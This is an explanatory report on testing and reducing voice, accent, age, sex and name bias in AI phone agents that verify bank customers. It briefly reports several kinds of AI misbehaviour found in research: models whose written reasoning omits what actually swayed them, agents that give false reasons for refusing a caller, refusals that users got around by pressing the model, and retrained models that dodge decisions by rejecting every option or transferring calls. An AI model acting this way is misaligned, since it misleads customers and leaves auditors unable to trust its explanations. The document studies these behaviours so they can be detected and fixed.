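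If a customer's account still lists his title as "Miss", an agent that compared his voice with that title would still treat his voice as suspicious even after it matched his new recording. The bank should tell the agent to rely on the recording.

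## Testing whether an agent uses voice or name

A bank that tells its agent to ignore voice mismatches still has to check whether the agent follows that instruction. The bank can't tell from real calls, because callers who sound different usually differ in other ways too. A customer with a deep voice may also have a poor phone line, a surname the agent mishears or an unusual request.

A paired-call test removes those differences. The bank places calls that use the same words and credentials and differ only in the caller's voice or the name on the account. If the agent refuses one voice more often than chance would explain, the voice caused the difference.

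### Setting up the calls

The bank or an outside auditor can run the test with invented customers on a copy of the bank's phone system. The copy should include the phone line, the transcriber, any fraud score and the tools for changing accounts. A test of the language model alone would miss a fraud score that depends on whether the caller's sex matches the record.

1. Create customers with complete records, including a title, date of birth, address and card number.
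2. Write a script for each kind of request, from hearing a balance to sending a card to a new address. Add a sheet of facts so that the caller can answer any question the agent might ask.
3. Prepare each script in many voices that differ in sex, age and accent, and play them over an ordinary phone line.
4. Place the calls in random order and reset the account after each one, since a failed call may raise the fraud score for the next.
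5. Repeat each call several times, because an agent may treat two identical calls differently.
6. Write down beforehand how large a difference the bank will accept.

To reveal a demographic expectation, the bank has to change both the voice and the record, as these invented refusal rates show.

| What the agent does | Female voice, "Mrs" | Male voice, "Mrs" | Female voice, "Mr" | Male voice, "Mr" |
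|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores voice | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Has trouble with male voices | 2% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Expects the voice to fit the record | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Suspects only men calling about women's accounts | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2% |

A bank that tested only Mrs Nowak's account would see 2% and 4% in each of the last three rows and couldn't tell them apart. In the second row, the bank needs a better transcriber or a different model, while the other two show the behaviour the bank has forbidden. The same design works for age, with one customer born in 1938 and another in 1998.

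The test should include women with low voices, men with high voices and old people who sound young, since the agent is most likely to misjudge them. The bank can also lower the pitch of one woman's recording without changing her words or timing. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that changing pitch this way altered how strongly audio models stereotyped a speaker by sex.

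To test whether an agent uses the name, the bank keeps the voice the same and changes "Nowak" to another surname. It needs several names from each origin, of similar length and difficulty, because otherwise it may only learn that agents mishear long names.

### What to record

The test should count every way in which a call can go worse for a genuine customer:

- a refusal
- extra questions or codes, and how many
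- a hold on the request
- a transfer to a member of staff
- a note about the caller
- a longer call.

Refusals are rare, and counting only refusals may miss other differences in how an agent treats callers. An agent could verify every caller and still ask deep-voiced women for a code twice as often as other callers, or leave a note like the one that led a colleague to treat Sam's call to TD as attempted fraud.

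Comparing two calls directly can reveal differences that rating each call separately misses. In their accent experiment, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues first had an AI judge rate each answer from 1 to 5, and found no significant effect of accent across the three models. When the judge instead compared pairs of answers to the same question, answers to the Eastern European-accented voices lost 192 comparisons and won 142, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Eighteen human raters, who didn't know which accent had prompted which answer, found a clearer gap. A bank could ask staff to read pairs of transcripts without knowing whose voice was in each, and say which caller got the better service.

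### Adding impostors

An agent that passed every caller would show no difference between voices, so testers should also use the same voices in calls with wrong credentials, including near misses such as the right card number with the wrong postcode.

Tests in which the caller gets a detail slightly wrong can reveal leniency. An agent that expects Mrs Nowak to sound like a woman in her sixties might overlook a wrong postcode from a caller who does. Genuine customers would never complain about this, but it would make the account easier for a thief with a suitable voice to steal.

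The bank can use these test calls to find out whether the agent enforces its checks, but not to estimate how much fraud it would miss by ignoring voices. A test call from an impostor who has all the right answers is identical to one from a genuine customer with the same voice. To estimate the missed fraud, the bank needs recordings of calls it later confirmed as fraud.

### Mishearing, sound or name

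Suppose a bank's agent refuses 9% of genuine callers who have a Polish accent and a Polish name, and 3% of those with a local accent and an English name. The agent may be mishearing the first group, reacting to how they sound, or reacting to their names. The bank can tell these causes apart by running every call three times, and each cause has a different remedy.

| Run | What the model receives | What could cause a gap | Gap in this example |
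|---|---|---|---|
| Normal call | Whatever it usually receives | Mishearing, sound, name or words | 6 points |
| Perfect transcript | The exact words, without sound | Name or words | 1 point |
| Sound and perfect transcript | The sound and the exact words | Sound, name or words | 3 points |

The second run removes both mishearing and sound, so the remaining 1-point gap comes from the name or the words. The third run puts the sound back but still gives the model the correct words, so the 2-point increase in the gap is the model's response to sound. The other 3 points in the normal call come from mishearing.

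If the two calls differ only in voice, their perfect transcripts are the same, so any gap in the second run is due to chance and shows how much the agent varies on its own. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) corrected for similar variation when they tested commercial voice models in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They generated some clips a second time with the same voice and words, measured how much the answers changed, and subtracted that from the effect of changing the voice.

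The bank must compare the gaps between groups within each run, not the overall refusal rates across runs, because switching from sound to text can change a model's decisions for everyone. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) tested six models on whether patients needed surgery. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when it read the patient's description, 75.3% when it heard the description, and 14.8% when it read a machine transcript of the speech, though the transcripts got only about 6% of the words wrong on average. A bank that compared spoken calls from Polish customers with typed ones would mistake this kind of instability for a reaction to accents.

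The subtraction is approximate because a model that has a perfect transcript may rely less on the sound than it does on a normal call, so the third run may understate the response to sound. The third run also does not apply to a transcript-only agent. For that agent, the difference between the first two runs comes from transcription errors or from a voice-based risk score, and the bank can separate these by fixing the score at the same value for every call.

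A person's wording can suggest where they come from. Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a Dalhousie University study in which language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. If the bank lets volunteers answer in their own words, even a perfect transcript will preserve those cues. A fixed script removes differences in wording, so only the name can differ.

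### How many calls to make

A small test can find a large problem. If an agent refuses half of all deep-voiced women, twenty calls will make that obvious. Smaller differences need many more, and the number for each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test will report a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

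Distinguishing a false rejection rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 calls per group. Extra checks are more common than refusals, so comparing their rates takes fewer calls. Distinguishing an extra-check rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 435 per group.

A short test can miss rare errors. If the agent refuses no genuine customers in 300 calls, its true refusal rate for them could still be as high as about 1%. A bank will want a much lower limit for accepting impostors, and ruling out a false acceptance rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 impostor calls with none accepted.

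Pairing can reduce these numbers. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, excludes pairs with the same outcome and checks whether the remaining failures fall mostly on one voice. If the agent refused only the deep voice in 30 pairs and only the other voice in 12, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If every script that fails in the voice with fewer failures also fails in the other, about 390 pairs are enough to distinguish 2% from 4%. If failures in the two voices are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the sample needed.

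Thousands of calls from a few voices provide less evidence than the number of calls suggests. If the agent refuses one woman because of her lisp, more calls in her voice will repeat that result without showing how it treats other women. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), which tests 12 audio models with recordings of real people, therefore treats each speaker as the unit of analysis. It shuffles whole speakers between groups at random 10,000 times and checks how often this produces a gap as large as the real one.

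Using the same voice for several calls can greatly increase the sample size a test needs. If outcomes for calls in the same voice have a correlation of 0.05, twenty voices per group will always provide less information than 400 independent calls per group, however many calls use each voice. With ten calls in each voice, the bank would need about 165 voices per group to match 1,140 independent calls per group.

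The test that also varies the record needs fewer voices, because each voice calls about both Mrs and Mr Nowak's accounts. If a lisp causes trouble on both, its effect cancels out. If the agent is equally suspicious of both kinds of mismatch, about 570 calls for each combination of voice and title will distinguish 2% from 4%. If it suspects only men who call about women's accounts, the bank needs about 1,900 for each, or 7,600 in all. That would be a lot of work for human testers, but software can place many calls at once.

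The bank needs more calls to show that a gap is negligible than to find one. If the agent refuses 2% of both groups, the bank needs about 3,400 independent calls per group for an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than one percentage point. The bank should also choose its main comparisons in advance. If it makes twenty unrelated comparisons at the 5% level, it can expect one false alarm even from an agent that ignores voices.

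### What similar experiments have found

Researchers have used matched voices and names to test how models answer questions, give advice and describe people. None of the experiments below tested identity verification, so a bank can't use their figures to estimate how often its agent will refuse someone. The experiments do show which effects are plausible and how much the results depend on the task.

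Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two commercial models that take in speech directly, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. They generated audio of 120 texts in 24 voices, which varied in sex, age and accent, and asked each model comprehension questions. OpenAI's model answered 93.8% correctly for American-accented voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Scores for Indian and Spanish accents fell in between, and the gaps between age groups were about 3 points. They didn't test the models on perfect transcripts, so the results don't show how much of these gaps came from mishearing.

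Mishearing is less likely to explain some of the age differences in *MedVoiceBias*, though it can't be ruled out. Tam and Chen gave six models 170 clinical cases in 36 synthetic voices cloned from real speakers. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery for 85.3% of patients with young voices and 73.5% of those with old ones. Four models treated young and old voices significantly differently. That number rose to five when Tam and Chen told the models to work out the diagnosis before deciding, although the average gap shrank from 4.9 to 3.7 points. The same instruction removed the differences by sex, which had affected three models.

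Some of that gap may not be prejudice, since a doctor might have good reason to consider a patient's age. Tam and Chen also treated every answer as independent, even though the old voices they used came from only six people. This makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Effects tend to be largest when the prompt invites the model to guess. Holtermann and colleagues played eight models recordings of men and women saying the same things, and asked them to choose between descriptions such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest stereotyping. They then replaced the voice with a transcript and a typically male or female name. For occupations, the voice multiplied the odds of a stereotyped answer by about 1.9, and the name by about 1.3. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

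Effects were much smaller when the model had a professional task. Lin and colleagues scored how much the model's answers differed between groups, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). Across the 12 models, the average difference between male and female voices was 14 when the model suggested hobbies but only 2 when it assessed a job candidate. On the job task, five models still showed significant differences by sex. Only one model showed significant differences in the larger of two accent tests, which used 406 speakers. Checking a caller's identity is probably more like the job task than the hobby task, because the agent has a defined question to answer. But most of these models were small, and a rare refusal might barely change an average.

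Other tests have found little or no effect. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that nine models were relatively unaffected by speakers' demographic traits and much more sensitive to language and to the order of the answer options. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), a frustrated tone of voice had no clear effect on accuracy. But many of the margins of error were 5 points or more in each direction, so the test could have missed an effect that would matter to a bank.

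*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) used the same three models and six accents as *The Voice Behind the Words*, but measured automatically whether each answer stayed on topic. The share of poor answers ranged from 15% to 33% across groups, but the differences weren't statistically significant. One model's answers to the woman with an Eastern European accent were shorter but stayed on topic better than its answers to the man with the same accent. This doesn't fully agree with the finding in *The Voice Behind the Words* that a woman's voice with this accent drew the least helpful advice. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of an accent from that of the individual speaker, because they used only one voice for each combination of accent and sex.

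A model can show bias on one test and not on another. In *VoiceBBQ*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the speaker's sex and accent made almost no difference to Qwen2-Audio's answers to multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, but significantly changed LLaMA-Omni's. But Lin and colleagues found significant differences by sex in Qwen2-Audio on all five of their tasks, and Holtermann and colleagues found no significant bias in LLaMA-Omni. A vendor's fairness certificate based on another task is therefore weak evidence about how its agent will verify customers.

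The bank should also rerun the test after every change of model or prompt. An agent may seem fair only because it can't recognise the trait, and may start stereotyping when the vendor installs a better model. In Holtermann and colleagues' experiment, the models that stereotyped least were poor at telling men's voices from women's, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stereotyped most, identified the speaker's sex correctly 99% of the time.

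For names, the most relevant evidence comes from mortgage lending. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) added deposits to bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Each deposit was labelled only with a US payment code and the sender's name. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from senders with English names and 74.0% of deposits from senders with non-English names.

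The rate was 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but fell to 52.9% when Toles and colleagues wrote the same names in the Latin alphabet. For Spanish and French names, it was 46.4%. GPT-5.5 picked out none of the English, Spanish or French personal names, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out 40% of the English names and 95% of the Spanish and French ones.

The models were asked what "could be" foreign, which encourages speculation, and each figure for a single model and language rests on only ten names. Calling a deposit foreign is also different from refusing a customer. But an agent told to look for anything unusual has a similarly open task, and the name "Nowak" alone might count as unusual. Toles and colleagues reduced the gap between English and non-English names from 58 to 33 points by having the models rate their confidence in each deposit and keeping only those with the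 top rating.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

Asking the agent why it refused a call would take much less work. The answer might be useful, but the bank can't assume it is complete.

Models often don't mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent, but a model can still write a sensible explanation that omits the deciding factor.

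Asking the agent to describe the caller doesn't help much either, because an agent that can't or won't name a caller's accent or age may still act on it. For *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also asked their three models to name speakers' accents. The models were right 19.4% of the time, when guessing would give 16.7%, and called nearly everyone American, but the quality of their answers still varied with the accent. A built-in safeguard stopped GPT-4o's audio model from saying whether Holtermann and colleagues' speakers were male or female. The smaller GPT-4o mini never correctly named a speaker's age group in Tam and Chen's tests. When it reasoned before answering, it still recommended surgery for 8.4% of patients with young voices and 5.4% of those with old ones.

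Paired calls can show when the agent's explanation is wrong. Suppose the agent refuses a deep-voiced caller, giving the reason "the security answers did not match", but accepts the same answers in a higher voice. Either it misheard the first caller or the stated reason is false. To find out which, the bank can give the agent the perfect transcript along with the audio. If the agent still refuses the deep voice, mishearing can't be the reason. The bank should repeat the pair several times to rule out chance.

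Citibank's employees knew the reasons they wrote were false. A model may give a false reason without any such knowledge, but it misleads the customer in the same way.

### What call logs can add

A good log records what each part of the system received and did, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. For each call, it should include:

- the words the model received, or the audio if it received sound
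- the result of each credential check
- every risk score, with the inputs that produced it
- each action the agent took, with the time
- any note it left for staff
- the version of the model and its instructions.

The order of events often helps show why an agent asked for more proof. If separate code had already confirmed the caller's answers, the answers can't be the reason. If the agent ordered an extra check before the caller had answered anything, the reason must come from the greeting, the phone number, the record or a score. Searching staff notes for words such as "sounded", "accent" or "young" may turn up suspicions that the agent never mentioned to the caller.

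The bank can also use logs of real calls to check whether the test resembles ordinary use. If the agent challenges 1% of callers in the test and 6% of real callers who gave correct answers, the scripts probably leave out something that triggers challenges. Logs don't show how the model combined a voice with a name in a single decision, but the bank can use them to choose which calls to repeat with a different voice.

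### The limits of synthetic voices

Synthetic voices make a large test affordable, but a label such as "Indian English" doesn't guarantee an Indian accent. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), almost all the listeners thought that the African, Indian and Australian voices sold by the company ElevenLabs were American or British. A bank that tested its agent with those voices might find no difference between accents because the voices barely differed in accent. The bank should first check that people who know each accent can identify it in the voices.

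All the voices in Shamsaie and Modarressi's test came from one Google speech generator, so the models may have reacted partly to how that generator imitates an accent. The researchers compared ten other audio models' results on synthetic speech with results from 60 hours of real conversation. Groups that did badly with synthetic speech tended to do badly with real speech too, with a correlation of 0.86. That is encouraging, but they had no such check for the two commercial models. They recommend using several generators alongside real recordings.

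If a bank uses synthetic-voice detection, a good detector will flag every test call, because the calls use synthetic voices. The bank can switch the detector off during the test, but the detector might itself work worse for some voices, so the bank then has to test it separately on recordings of real people.

Recordings of real people avoid these problems but can't respond when the agent asks an unexpected question. Live volunteers can respond, but they can't repeat a call in exactly the same way. Voice conversion, which changes a speaker's voice but keeps the words, is a compromise. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, 24 participants spoke to an AI system and heard their own words in voices of another sex or accent. A tester could use voice conversion to talk live with the bank's agent in several voices. The final round of testing should still include people speaking in their own voices,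 especially trans customers, very old customers and people with speech disorders, whom synthetic voices are likely to represent badly.

### When the bank doesn't know who its customers are

A test with invented customers can't show how many real ones the agent refuses. To find that out, the bank would have to compare refusal rates across groups of real customers, and it usually lacks the data. It may have each customer's title and date of birth, but probably no record of their accent, ethnic origin or whether they are trans.

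The bank could guess customers' origins from their surnames, but wrong guesses would make a difference in refusal rates look smaller. Suppose the agent refuses 4% of one group and 2% of another, and the bank misclassifies a fifth of each group. The measured rates would be 3.6% and 2.4%, so the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.2, and the number of calls needed to detect it would rise from about 1,140 to about 3,170 per group. A small gap between guessed groups is therefore poor evidence that the agent treats the real groups equally.

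Even accurate records may not describe what the agent hears. Tam and Chen checked 200 profiles from a public collection of voices and found that in 23% of them the speaker's stated age or sex differed from what listeners perceived. Age accounted for 18 points and sex for 5. They then kept only speakers whose age and sex were obvious, which suited their experiment. A bank should deliberately include speakers whose voices don't fit their records, because customers like Mrs Nowak are the ones it most needs to test.

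A paid panel of volunteers could provide better data. They would describe themselves, call about test accounts in their own voices, and agree to let listeners judge how they sound. The bank could then compare results by how callers describe themselves and by how listeners hear them. If women whom listeners take for men get more extra checks on accounts marked "Mrs" than on accounts marked "Mr", the agent is using the mismatch between voice and title, even if the average for all women looks fine.

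## Stopping an agent from using voice or name

Suppose a bank's paired-call test shows that its agent asks deep-voiced women for a code twice as often as other callers. The bank can keep the voice from the model, tell the model to ignore it, or retrain the model to react to it less. Only the first option guarantees that the model won't react to the voice, but it has drawbacks, and the model still receives the customer's name.

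### Keeping the sound from the model

He and colleagues base their case for withholding audio on the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule dating to at least 1975. Under this rule, each part of a system should get only the access and information its job requires. A PDF reader doesn't need the microphone, and a bank teller who can see a customer's balance usually can't see her credit history. A firm should ask whether its agent needs sound and, if so, how much. An agent that only has to understand a request and carry it out can often work from a transcript.

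In the promotion experiment, GPT-4o favoured the male voices, though all 43 voices spoke the same sentence. Accurate transcripts of the recordings would have been identical, so a model reading only the transcripts could not have favoured the men.

With only a transcript, the model also can't detect hesitation, or a second person in the room telling the customer what to say, which may be the best sign that a scam is in progress. It also depends on the transcriber, and in the tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, French accents hurt transcript-only agents more than direct-audio ones. A bank that switched to transcripts to protect customers with accents could refuse more of them. It should first compare both designs on its own customers' accents, and have the agent confirm spellings.

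Critics might reply that training models to refuse improper requests is simpler, and that photographs reveal personal traits too. He and colleagues answer that people can get round today's refusals, and that speech is unusually easy to strip of those traits, because the model can be given the words without the voice. Their answer is convincing for a bank's agent, which has a narrow job, but it wouldn't suit a language tutor that corrects pronunciation.

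A bank could instead disguise the voice before the model receives it, but this works less well. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) tested shifting recordings to a common pitch. One model, Qwen3-Omni, still identified the speaker's sex correctly 66.2% of the time, down from 99.9%, and its score on a general test of audio understanding fell from 75.0% to 69.3%. Ordinary voice conversion also keeps the original speaker's accent, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026).

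An agent can still use speaker verification when its language model receives no audio. A separate module can compare the caller's audio with the customer's earlier recording and return only a score. Having code apply the threshold and pass on "match", "no match" or "no recording" would be safer, because the customer's name may influence how a model interprets a borderline score. The module shouldn't return an estimate of the caller's age or sex.

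### Hiding names and titles

A model that receives no sound can still read "Mrs Teresa Nowak, born 1958". As *MortarBench* showed with bank deposits, a name alone can change how a model judges a transaction. The bank can hide these details as well:

1. The transcriber sends the caller's answers to separate code.
2. The code finds the record and checks the answers against it.
3. Software replaces the name in the transcript with a neutral placeholder before the model reads it.
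4. The model receives the result of the check, the request and a list of actions it may take.
5. If the agent has to read the name back, the code inserts it into the spoken reply.

The placeholder software will sometimes miss a name, especially when a caller spells it out or corrects it halfway through. The model also can't work out that "Novak" was probably "Nowak", so the matching code has to allow for similar spellings.

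Other details can reveal a customer's origin. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models anonymised résumés that mentioned a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Race was probably part of the reason, because the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals for race, though the colleges also differ in other ways.

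A bank record contains many clues to how a customer might sound, including a maiden name, a place of birth and regular payments to a Polish grocer. The agent needs none of these to replace a card, so it should receive transactions only when the customer asks about one.

Some banks will still want a direct-audio agent, perhaps because their transcriber handles local accents badly. They can let the agent handle the conversation but use separate code to decide which requests need an extra check and whether the caller has passed it. The agent could still be curt with some callers or transfer them needlessly, but it could not hold a payment because of how someone sounds.

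### Telling the agent to ignore the cue

An instruction costs almost nothing, and a bank should write one whatever else it does. It might read:

> Use only the verification tool's result to decide whether a caller has proved their identity. Do not ask for more proof, hold or refuse a request, transfer the call, or write a note because of the caller's voice, accent, apparent age or sex, name, or title. If you cannot understand an answer, ask the caller to repeat or spell it. Ask every caller for a code before carrying out any request on the high-risk list.

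The rule covers transfers and notes because an agent that isn't allowed to refuse a caller can still pass its suspicion to someone who can. It also lets the agent ask how a name is spelled, since a model that took the ban on considering accents too literally might guess at a name it hadn't understood.

Instructions like this can fail in realistic tests even when they work in simple ones. Karvonen and Marks tried four warnings against bias on models that were screening job applicants. With short, simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about two percentage points or less. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap rose to 11 points for Mistral Small and to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having the commercial models reason before they answered removed the gap,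 but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers removed the company's language about diversity. A bank therefore can't assume it knows which customers a failed instruction will hurt. The study used written applications and 2025 models, so the size of the gaps won't carry over to phone calls. But a bank's real prompt is also full of detail, such as fraud warnings and rules on when to transfer a call, so the bank should test its instruction inside that prompt.

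*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from audio too. It asked models to infer personal traits from voices, then repeated the questions after instructing six of the models not to make such inferences. The table gives the average share of questions those six refused.

| Trait | Refused without the instruction | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.8% | 99.9% |
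| Social class | 7.2% | 55.2% |
| Age | 1.2% | 31.6% |
| Accent | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| Sex | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The instruction almost eliminated guesses about income and did nothing about sex, the trait behind most of the mismatches that bank customers have reported.

A study by He and colleagues found that a model can follow a rule when given text but break it when given audio. They told GPT-4o to refuse if anyone asked it to infer a person's emotions in a workplace, then had a user press it to answer anyway. It refused for all 12 written sentences but for only 43.1% of 174 recordings of actors speaking them. In another version of the test, it refused for 86.8% of the recordings. So a rule that works in typed tests may work much less reliably on the phone.

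### Training a model not to name a trait

Developers have also trained models to limit how they describe speakers. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions that sound alone can't answer, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and it put race and gender identity in this group. For traits that a voice might plausibly reveal, such as accent, it trained the model to hedge, for example by saying that someone sounds British. An early version handled 60% of these questions as intended, and the release version handled 84%.

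OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on varied voices so that it would treat speakers alike. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model scored slightly but not significantly lower with 27 varied English voices than with OpenAI's own system voices. Its refusals didn't vary with the voice either. But general-knowledge questions have right answers whoever asks them, so such tests would not detect a model that uses voice when it makes a judgement, as GPT-4o did in the promotion experiment.

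The training did make GPT-4o refuse more often. In the experiments by He and colleagues, it refused every plain question about a speaker's sex, though they also found ways to get around the refusals. Wang and colleagues later asked 13 models about eight traits, using more than 22,000 clips of real speech. Nine models, most of them open, named the speaker's sex correctly 92.9% of the time on average and refused 0.6% of the time. GPT-4o's audio model refused 63.4% of the time and was right only 4.3% of the time. In tests by Thebaud and colleagues, however, it was nearly always right when it did name a speaker's sex, so the low score doesn't mean it couldn't tell.

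Refusing to describe a speaker limits what a model says, but the speaker's voice can still affect its decisions. GPT-4o would not say whether a speaker was a man or a woman, but it still promoted men more often. A bank is better off with a model that readily mentions a Polish accent but treats every caller alike than with one that never mentions accents but asks Polish callers for more proof. If a vendor advertises its model's refusals, the bank still needs to know whether the model treats callers alike.

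### Training on cases where the profile misleads

Another approach lets the model describe a speaker but trains it not to base its decision on that description. In *SpeakerLLM*, Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026) built a language model that compares two recordings in writing. It describes the noise and echo in each recording, then how well the speakers' profiles match, and finally decides whether the speakers are the same person. The profile includes sex, age band, region, and the pitch and brightness of the voice.

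Many people share a profile, and one person's profile can seem to change between recordings. Nam and colleagues therefore included training examples that a model would get wrong if it judged identity by profile alone, such as two different women of the same age and region, or two recordings of one person that suggest different ages.

With such a system, a supervisor reading the log of Mrs Nowak's call might see that the apparent ages conflicted but the recordings still matched, which would be more useful than a score alone. However, the researchers check the written evidence against the labels they used to build the training examples. This tests whether the description is accurate, not whether it led to the verdict. They also trained the model on celebrity interviews and audiobooks, not phone calls. A bank that used it would also be estimating every caller's sex, age and region, which it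 would be better off not knowing.

The training examples are the part worth copying. An agent that checks identity could learn from calls by genuine customers whose voices don't fit the record and by impostors whose voices do.

### Penalising different outcomes

Training can also punish a model directly for treating two voices differently. The developer makes pairs of calls with the same words and credentials but different voices, and trains the model to minimise

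loss = error on call A + error on call B + λ × (outcome A − outcome B)²

where λ sets how much a difference counts. Suppose the right outcome for both calls is no extra check, but the model gives the higher voice a 10% chance of one and the deeper voice a 30% chance. The difference is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and with λ at 5 it adds 0.2 to the loss. Training then adjusts the model to bring the total down.

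Without the two error terms, a model could remove the difference by checking everyone or checking nobody. For the same reason, some pairs should include an impostor who gives wrong answers, whom the agent should refuse whichever voice the impostor has. The pairs also need to vary the title on the account, or the model may learn to treat voices alike only when the title is "Mrs".

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes speech-recognition research that used this method, altering recordings to change the speaker's apparent sex, age or education. Accent is harder to change because ordinary voice conversion preserves it, so both recordings in a pair have the same accent. In other research the survey covers, adding accented speech to the training data improved recognition only for the accents added, and one model made more errors on some accents than before.

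The training calls should also closely resemble the agent's real work. Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, trained three audio models to avoid sex stereotypes in multiple-choice questions. For female voices, Qwen2-Audio chose the answer that defied the stereotype 43% of the time before training and 99% after training for that same test. When it was trained on a different multiple-choice test instead, it chose that answer on the original test 41% of the time, slightly less often than before any training. The effects on longer tasks, such as giving career advice, were also inconsistent.

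After one of the three models, LLaMA-Omni, was trained to give neutral answers on one test, it often rejected all the options on the other, although the prompt told it to choose one. A bank's agent might likewise learn to avoid unequal decisions by transferring every difficult call to staff. After retraining the agent, the bank should count transfers as well as refusals.

### Removing the trait inside the model

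A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average activations for text about men and text about women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new activation's position along that direction shows how "male" or "female" the model's representation is. They then moved every activation to the midpoint:

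v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is the position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If text about men averages 3 and text about women averages −1, the midpoint is 1, and every applicant's position becomes 1. The rest of the activation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for both race and sex, throughout the model, while it made its decisions.

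Editing the model's internal representations worked far better than the written warnings. In the realistic hiring tests, gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But this method requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a commercial model can't use it without the developer's help. The researchers also edited representations of text, and a model may represent a speaker's sex differently when it processes audio.

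For voices, Al Ali and colleagues attached a small classifier to predict a speaker's sex from the output of the part of the model that processes sound. They then reversed the classifier's training signal to train this part to produce output from which the classifier could not predict sex. At the same time, they trained the model on ordinary audio tasks to preserve its other skills. They used 4,000 samples.

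The last column below shows how strongly each model associated male and female voices with stereotyped words. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

| Model | Sex named correctly | Score for audio understanding | Odds ratio for stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% → 46.0% | 42.1% → 46.6% | 1.49 → 1.11 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% → 54.5% | 75.0% → 71.3% | 1.27 → 1.11 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96.4% → 50.8% | 75.3% → 73.5% | 1.28 → 1.20 |

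The associations weakened in every model, with little loss of other skills. But the models lost less of them than the fall in correct answers suggests. Nemotron declined to answer for 37% of the voices and was right about 81% of the rest. Qwen3-Omni scored near chance because it called 95.5% of speakers female. If an agent with that fault still compared voices with customers' titles, it might find a mismatch on almost every call from a man. The agent's suspicions would then be worse than before, even though the bank had removed most of the model's ability to tell the sexes apart.

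Al Ali and colleagues then tried to train models that could still recognise a speaker's sex but would ignore it unless someone asked. This mostly failed. 86% of the Qwen3-Omni versions and 84% of the Nemotron versions saved during training were more biased than the original models, and the best were only slightly less biased. The researchers blame their training data, which rewarded short, confident answers and included some openly stereotyped ones.

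*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) notes that removing a trait completely can harm uses that need it. A medical assistant may need to know a patient's sex, but an agent that replaces bank cards doesn't, so a bank has less to lose from complete removal than most firms. Accent is a harder case because a model has to adjust to a caller's accent to understand her. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that a trait can be tied to information the task requires, and that partial removal can give a false sense of protection. The bank should therefore judge an edited model by its decisions in paired calls, not by whether it can still name the trait.

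### What developers let operators ask for

If a bank writes a discriminatory rule into its prompt, the model might refuse to follow it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction from an operator, a firm that builds products on Claude, if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. By default, it should never facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics, even if the operator wants it to.

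An instruction to refuse women with deep voices should fall under that ban wherever it is clearly illegal. An instruction to ask one more question when a voice seems unusual is a less certain case, because preventing fraud is a plausible business reason for it. In the US, the answer may also depend on whether the caller has a credit card or a savings account, and the model may not have that information.

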